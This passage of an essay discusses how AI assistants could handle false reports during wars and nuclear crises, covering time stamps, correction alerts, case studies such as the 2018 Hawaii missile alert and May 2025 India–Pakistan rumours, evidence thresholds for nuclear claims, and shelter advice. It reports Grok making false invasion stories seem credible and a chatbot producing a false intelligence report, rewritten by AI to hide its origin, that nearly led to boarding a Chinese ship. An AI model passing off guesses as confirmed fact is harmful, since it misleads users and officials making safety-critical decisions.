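| Time stamp in the answer | Anyone who reads the answer or a screenshot of it | Stamps given to models, not shown to readers |
| "Still developing" notice | People reading early answers | How often Google displays its notice, not whether it works |
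| Recheck when a conversation resumes | Users who return | Simulated conversations about everyday tasks |
| Alert | Users who have left | Corrections in a simulated Facebook feed |

The simplest safeguard is a time stamp. It should give the time of the search, because an answer written at 11pm may rest on pages the assistant found at 9pm. Putting it in the first sentence makes it more likely to appear in a screenshot. Someone who sees "as of 9pm on Monday" on Thursday knows that the answer is old, though not what has changed. There seems to be no published test of whether readers notice these stamps or check again because of them.

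A notice can explain why the time matters. In 2021, Google began showing one on English-language searches in the United States when a topic was new and few sources had covered it. The notice reads "It looks like these results are changing quickly" and warns that reliable sources can take time to add information. Google's example was a search about a filmed UFO.

Google's notice seems to be very rare. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) ran 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and the notice appeared for two, two and ten of them respectively. The queries came from social media posts and were not chosen for breaking news, so a low number was likely, but the result gives little reason to think the notice covers most new rumours. The study didn't measure the notice's effect on readers.

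Google can remove its notice about a developing story once better sources appear, but a chat assistant's "still developing" label would remain in a saved answer for years. The app could instead display the notice above the conversation and update it whenever the user opens the conversation. Users would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every war question, so the company should show it only when the main facts are unconfirmed.

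Alerts are the only design that can reach someone who never reopens the conversation, and social networks already use them. Twitter introduced them for Community Notes in February 2023, according to Social Media Today (2023). Meta added similar alerts to Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025 (Adiele, *Meta Expands Community Notes With Alerts on Corrected Posts*, 2025). X now waits until a note has been visible for 24 hours before notifying people who liked, reposted or replied to the post, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). Since a note typically takes about 15 hours to appear, the alert would arrive about 39 hours after the post. In July 2026 Musk announced that X would also send direct messages.

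The best evidence that late corrections work comes from Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020). Two academics showed 2,000 Americans an imitation Facebook feed with up to five false stories, then showed some of them a second feed with corrections. On average, the corrections cut the number who believed a story by 49%. However, Avaaz is a campaign group that wanted Facebook to adopt such corrections, and participants saw the corrections soon after the false stories. In earlier trials of the correction design, more than half the users doubted that the corrections were real because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. An AI company should therefore tell users about correction alerts before it sends the first one.

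No published study appears to have tested correction alerts from an AI assistant. To send them, a company would have to keep users' questions and search old answers for the false claim. In a war zone, an alert on a phone's lock screen that mentions an air base could endanger the owner at a checkpoint. Alerts should therefore be optional and show only that an earlier answer has changed, with the details inside the app. The company should send them only when the new evidence is strong and the mistake could affect someone's safety, because a wrong alert would spread a second false report to people who had stopped asking.

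## False reports in crises between nuclear-armed states

In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, ministers and generals could be among those who act on a false report, and a correction the next morning would come too late for them. Researchers use the term "crisis stability" for how unlikely a crisis is to end in nuclear use. A false report reduces that stability by giving one side a reason to strike first or to hit back harder.

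*Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020), the opening chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, describes how the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 might have unfolded with social media. President Kennedy had days to deliberate before he told Americans about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Today, independent analysts might publish satellite pictures of the missiles before he spoke, and officers who wanted an invasion might leak the plan to force him to act.

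### How a false report could lead to escalation

The book and later work suggest four routes: public pressure, officials who react directly, intelligence reports and panic.

People who believe the enemy has just bombed a hospital may demand revenge. A leader who responds with a public threat may then find it hard to back down, as Kelly Greenhill argues in another chapter. Jablanski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe as evidence that the public dislikes inaction after a provocation. In the study's two survey experiments in China, people disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. But they also approved of vague threats that the government never carried out, so a leader may be able to satisfy an angry public with tough talk.

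Another survey experiment suggests that public opinion can depend heavily on what people believe the facts are. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Neither study tested false reports, and approving of a strike in a survey is different from pressing a president to order one. The studies support the idea that a false report could change public opinion, but not that public opinion would then change a leader's decision.

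Officials can also react to a false report themselves. Some leaders read raw social media feeds alongside their intelligence briefings, and foreign governments study those leaders' posts for signs of their intentions. Officials may even come to believe their own side's propaganda. Jeffrey Lewis describes how Russian sources spread a false story that American missile defences in Europe could secretly hold nuclear missiles. Russian arms control negotiators later cited the story as proof that the United States was breaking its agreements.

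A false claim can enter an intelligence report if an analyst copies it from a public source or an AI tool. A commander who reads the report sees an official document and may not know where the claim came from. Before the Iraq war, an informant known as Curveball invented a story about weapons laboratories that reached American leaders through intelligence reports.

Civilian panic is the least direct way a false report could escalate a crisis. If a rumour sends thousands of people out of a city, the other side might think those people's own government is clearing it before an attack.

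Disbelieving a true report can also be dangerous. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that AI-made deception was eroding leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A leader who dismissed a genuine video of enemy troops withdrawing might order an unnecessary attack.

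### Pakistan's nuclear warning to Israel in 2016

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left that office seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry then tweeted that the story was entirely false.

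The case shows that a senior official of a nuclear-armed state can respond publicly to a fake story without making a basic check. Nobody has produced evidence that the story led Pakistan to change the readiness of its nuclear forces, and the two countries share no border and were not fighting each other.

Asif's reply also made real news out of an invented threat. An assistant that told users "Pakistan has warned Israel about its nuclear weapons" would have described the tweet accurately but misled them, because Israel had never made the threat Asif was answering. The assistant should have said so in the same sentence. A quick check of who was Israel's defence minister would have exposed the fake.

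### Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false official warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It ended, "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise, and the recording used for the exercise had included the same words. He later said he had thought the attack was real, according to the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated.

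The military knew within minutes that nobody had fired a missile. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the warning, at 8:45.

Residents were terrified, but American commanders had their own sensors and did not need to rely on a phone alert. There is no sign that North Korea, the country most people suspected, reacted. The case is good evidence that mass fear need not change military decisions, but weaker evidence about a crisis in which two armies are already firing at each other and watching for signs of an attack.

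The false alert also shows that the best available authority can be wrong. If someone had asked an assistant at 8:15 whether to take shelter, the right answer would have been yes. The assistant could not have known that the alert was a mistake, and the user would have lost half an hour indoors.

### Indian television in May 2025

The false television reports that Indian troops had entered Pakistan were potentially more dangerous than most wartime rumours. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning for many years, once listed the loss of a large part of the country's territory among the conditions for using them. A Pakistani official who believed the reports might have thought Pakistan was approaching that point.

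The channels did not treat the news as dangerous. The Reuters Institute describes a presenter on Times Now Navbharat clapping at the supposed invasion and saying it would be "a lot of fun" if the navy set fire to Karachi's port. Jency Jacob, who edits the fact-checking site BOOM, said editors used to vet a story before it reached the presenter, but some presenters now read out messages from their phones. He thought the channels may have been frustrated that the government was telling them so little. Indian audiences had felt less need to invent news when officials showed pictures of the first strikes.

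Some viewers asked Grok whether the invasion was real, and the fact-checker Uzair Rizvi said its mistakes made the false stories seem more credible.

Pakistan's commanders had a much better source in their own soldiers on the border. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found no evidence that even a piloted aircraft from either country had entered the other's airspace. Despite what the study calls exceptional levels of false information, both governments tried to limit the escalation and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

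Fighting intensified late on 9 May, the day of the invasion reports, but the timing alone doesn't show that television contributed. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) reports that the United States and others feared rapid escalation and pressed for a ceasefire. India and Pakistan were exchanging real missile and drone attacks at the time, which is enough to explain both the intensification and the fear.

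A nuclear claim the next day was harder to judge. Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Asif, the defence minister, then said that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. An assistant could have reported both statements and added that a meeting would not by itself mean that anyone was preparing the weapons.

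### The rumours about Kirana Hills

Social media users also claimed in May 2025 that India had struck Kirana Hills, an area in Pakistan's Punjab province that reportedly contains nuclear installations, and caused a radiation leak. Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency* describes posts claiming that radiation had been detected nearby. On 12 May the Indian Air Force said it had not hit the hills.

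Three days later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said it knew of no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. PTI's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) quotes a spokesperson, and The Wire's *No radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* repeats the same statement, as given to The Indian Express, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

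The IAEA had answered a question about radiation, not about missiles. Later that year, a satellite image from June 2025 appeared to show where a missile had struck the hills, according to The Free Press Journal's *Satellite Images Indicate Possible Indian Missile Strike On Pakistan’s Kirana Hills*. Damien Symon, the analyst who posted the image, said the missile had hit a hillside with nothing of value there, RNA Media reported. An assistant that cited the IAEA to dismiss the whole story might therefore have rejected a true report of a strike.

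| Claim | Best evidence | What an assistant could say |
|---|---|---|
| A missile hit somewhere in the hills | India's denial, and one analyst's reading of a later satellite image | It may well have happened, despite the denial |
| The missile damaged a nuclear weapons site | The same analyst saw nothing of value where it struck | There is no good evidence of this |
| The strike caused a radiation leak | The IAEA had no information about any leak | There is no evidence of this |

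A denial from either government would be weak evidence that no nuclear site had been hit. India would not want to admit hitting one, even by accident, and Pakistan would not want to reveal the damage. In most other wartime disputes, at least one side has a reason to publicise an attack.

The IAEA's statement is strong evidence against a large radioactive release but weaker evidence against local contamination. The agency inspects some of Pakistan's civilian nuclear plants but not its weapons sites, and its statement covered only the information it had. A conventional missile that broke open a warhead could scatter plutonium over a small area without distant radiation monitors detecting it.

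The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites show why the location of a radiation reading matters. The IAEA reported radioactive and chemical contamination inside one site, while Gulf states detected nothing abnormal in their own countries, according to Michigan Public (2025). Iran's regulator announced that its devices had recorded no leak and that people living nearby had no cause for concern (Iran Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *Official Statement on the Absence of Nuclear Radiation at Bombed Sites* (2025)). Because the regulator belongs to a party to the fighting, the Gulf states' readings are a more useful check. Those governments have their own people to protect, but their monitors would miss a small leak hundreds of kilometres away.

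A report of no damage can also go out of date while a report of no rise in radiation remains accurate. On 2 March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that monitoring networks in countries bordering Iran showed no rise in radiation and that nothing yet indicated damage to a nuclear facility. *IAEA no elevated radiation in countries around Iran* (2026), published by the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, relayed both points. Satellite images from the same day showed new damage at the Natanz nuclear site, so an assistant that kept repeating both points would have been wrong about the damage.

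Later that month, military activity near the Bushehr nuclear power plant alarmed the IAEA for the third time in ten days. According to IANS's *IAEA reports strikes on Iranian facilities, no radiation risk detected* (2026), the reactor was reportedly undamaged and did not leak. A headline such as "Strike at nuclear plant" could describe those events accurately and still frighten readers into believing there had been a leak.

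### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a case in which false information got much closer to a military operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

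The report came from an analyst at the US Special Operations Command for the Pacific, who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made it look like any other report.

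Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to extracts in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Officials then looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the boarding.

The whole account rests on four unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other articles repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official refused to discuss specific intelligence but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification". The unnamed sources spoke against their employer's interest, but some may oppose the Pentagon's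 rapid adoption of AI and want to discredit it.

One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the claim about war is one person's opinion. A similar mistake in 1993 caused a diplomatic dispute rather than a war. The United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. No chatbot was involved in that case, so intelligence agencies can make this kind of error without AI.

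The chatbot in the 2026 case was an analyst's tool with access to secret files, and reporters have not established whether it was a commercial or government product. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often consumer assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini would make such a mistake when answering the public.

The case shows how rewriting can hide where a claim came from. The second AI step seems to have removed any sign that the first step's output was a guess. A chatbot's guess therefore needs a label that stays with it when someone copies it into another document. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors and said the military had no common standard for catching them.

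### Whether public rumours can move nuclear forces

Sceptics can point out that no public rumour led to a change in nuclear forces in any of these cases. Governments with nuclear weapons have radars, satellites and spies, and don't need a chatbot to find out whether missiles are coming. Their sensors can fail too, but officers can compare one with another. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Some aircraft had taken off by then, but nobody launched a nuclear weapon.

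Fear of nuclear war also gives leaders a reason to check reports before acting on them. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, draws on BASIC's earlier research into how India and Pakistan have ended their crises. According to BASIC, each side has some confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war, and their shared fear of nuclear war supports that confidence. A false television story can affect a decision about nuclear weapons only if leaders act on it despite this caution.

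In the book that popularised the worry, Jablanski and colleagues write that the causal mechanisms need more study. The Stanley Center's *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a summary of the discussions behind the book, says that much about social media's effect on international conflict is still unknown. Propaganda may harden opinions that people already hold rather than change them.

However, there are very few cases to judge from. The Stimson Center counts only two occasions, in 2019 and 2025, on which one nuclear-armed state used air power on another's territory. Even if false reports led to changes in nuclear readiness in half of all such crises, there would be a one-in-four chance that this happened in neither. Governments also keep such changes secret, so we might not know if one had occurred.

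The sensors that detect missiles can't reveal what the other side intends. Mike Pompeo, US secretary of state during the 2019 crisis, wrote in his memoir that Indian and Pakistani officials each told him the other side was preparing nuclear weapons. He says it took hours to persuade both that they were wrong. This is one man's account, and he doesn't blame social media, but it suggests that officials with secret intelligence can still hold a dangerous false belief about an opponent.

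The evidence suggests that a wrong answer from a public assistant is very unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself. It could more plausibly help provoke a minister's public threat, frighten a city's residents or add a false detail to an analyst's report. An assistant can reduce those risks with little extra effort by checking nuclear claims more carefully than other news.

### What to require before confirming a nuclear claim

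Suppose asserting a false report of a nuclear explosion is 99 times as bad as briefly withholding a true one. The assistant should then be at least 99% sure of a report before asserting it, according to the earlier threshold formula. An example with invented numbers shows why reaching that certainty normally takes confirmation from more than one authority.

Before seeing any evidence, the assistant puts the chance that a rumour of a nuclear explosion is true at 1 in 10,000. It then finds many posts describing a flash, which are 20 times as likely if the rumour is true. That raises the chance to only about 0.2%, because large conventional explosions also produce flashes and frightened posts. Next, a government reports that its instruments detected a nuclear explosion. Such a report is 1,000 times as likely if the explosion happened, so the chance rises to about 67%, still well below the threshold.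 If a second body with separate instruments confirms the explosion, and its report is equally strong evidence, the chance rises above 99.9%.

The calculation works only if the second body used its own instruments, because two governments could be repeating the same ally's announcement. At least one of the two bodies should be outside the war. The table gives similar rules for other claims.

| Claim | Evidence to require before asserting it | Where to check |
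|---|---|---|
| Someone has used a nuclear weapon | Two bodies with separate instruments, at least one of them neutral | Governments on and off the battlefield, earthquake agencies, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban |
| A state has put its nuclear forces on alert | An official order for the announcement, and separate evidence for any movement of weapons | The state's own leaders, other governments that track its forces |
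| A strike has hit a nuclear site | Dated images that independent analysts have matched to the place | Satellite companies, the IAEA |
| Radiation is leaking | Readings above the normal level from more than one monitor, with times and places | The IAEA, local and neighbouring countries' regulators |
| A leader is dead | A statement by the leader's own government, or two newsrooms with separate sources | State media, major news agencies |

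A state that announces a nuclear alert may not move its forces. In February 2022, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special level of duty, but American officials said they saw no change in how those forces were positioned. An assistant that reported only "Russia puts nuclear forces on alert" would have left out the more reassuring part of the news.

False reports that a leader has been killed or injured can cause harm before anyone checks them. In 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account falsely said that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured, and American share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. In a nuclear crisis, a report that an attack has killed a leader could make commanders think that the enemy is trying to destroy their chain of command.

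Governments sometimes hide a leader's death, so official silence doesn't settle a report that a leader has died. North Korea waited two days to announce Kim Jong Il's death. A newly released video of the leader doesn't settle the question unless something in it shows that it is recent. A live appearance in front of independent reporters is much better evidence that the leader is alive.

The IAEA may take days to comment, as it did on Kirana Hills. Until then, an assistant can use readings from any public radiation monitors near the site. It should give each monitor's distance from the site and the time of the reading, because monitors upwind of a leak may not detect it.

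Ten minutes after the first posts about a nuclear explosion, the assistant can say only that it has found no confirmation. Two hours later, if residents of the city are posting normally and several countries' monitoring agencies report nothing unusual, it can say that the explosion almost certainly did not happen.

### How to answer someone who asks whether to take shelter

The assistant should give the advice first and the evidence afterwards. It should not wait for two authorities, because shelter advice has a much lower threshold. If the user has received an official alert, the answer could be:

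"Yes, take shelter now. Go to a basement or the middle of a solid building, away from windows. Your emergency agency has issued a missile alert. I can't confirm a launch, but don't wait for confirmation. Stay there until officials cancel the alert."

If the user has seen only posts, the assistant should still say that going indoors is a sensible precaution, but make clear that it has found no official alert. Without that caveat, the answer could start the kind of panic the user is asking about. When search is slow or unavailable, the assistant should give the safety advice immediately.

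Cancelling advice to shelter requires more care than giving it. At 8:21 in Hawaii, an assistant might have found the agency's denial on social media while the warning was still on people's phones. It could have reported the denial and its time, and suggested staying inside for a few more minutes until the military or the governor confirmed the denial. An attacker could hack an agency's account to draw people out of their shelters, so it is worth waiting briefly for a second official source.

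If there has been a nuclear explosion, the advice must also cover fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down afterwards. American government guidance is to get inside quickly, since fallout may take ten minutes or more to arrive, and to stay there for at least 24 hours unless local officials say otherwise. The reason is that fallout loses most of its strength early. A common approximation is:

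radiation level after t hours = level after one hour × t^(−1.2)

By this formula, the level falls to about a tenth of its one-hour value after seven hours and to about 2% after 24 hours. Someone who drives away in the first hour could therefore receive a far higher dose than someone who waits in a basement. The formula describes fallout from a nuclear weapon, not a leak from a damaged reactor, where the right response might be to leave.

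If a reactor leak is suspected, the assistant should direct the user to the local emergency agency and nuclear regulator, and repeat any current instruction to stay indoors or evacuate. It should also explain that people should take iodine tablets only when health officials say to, not in response to a rumour, because the tablets protect only the thyroid gland, and only from radioactive iodine.
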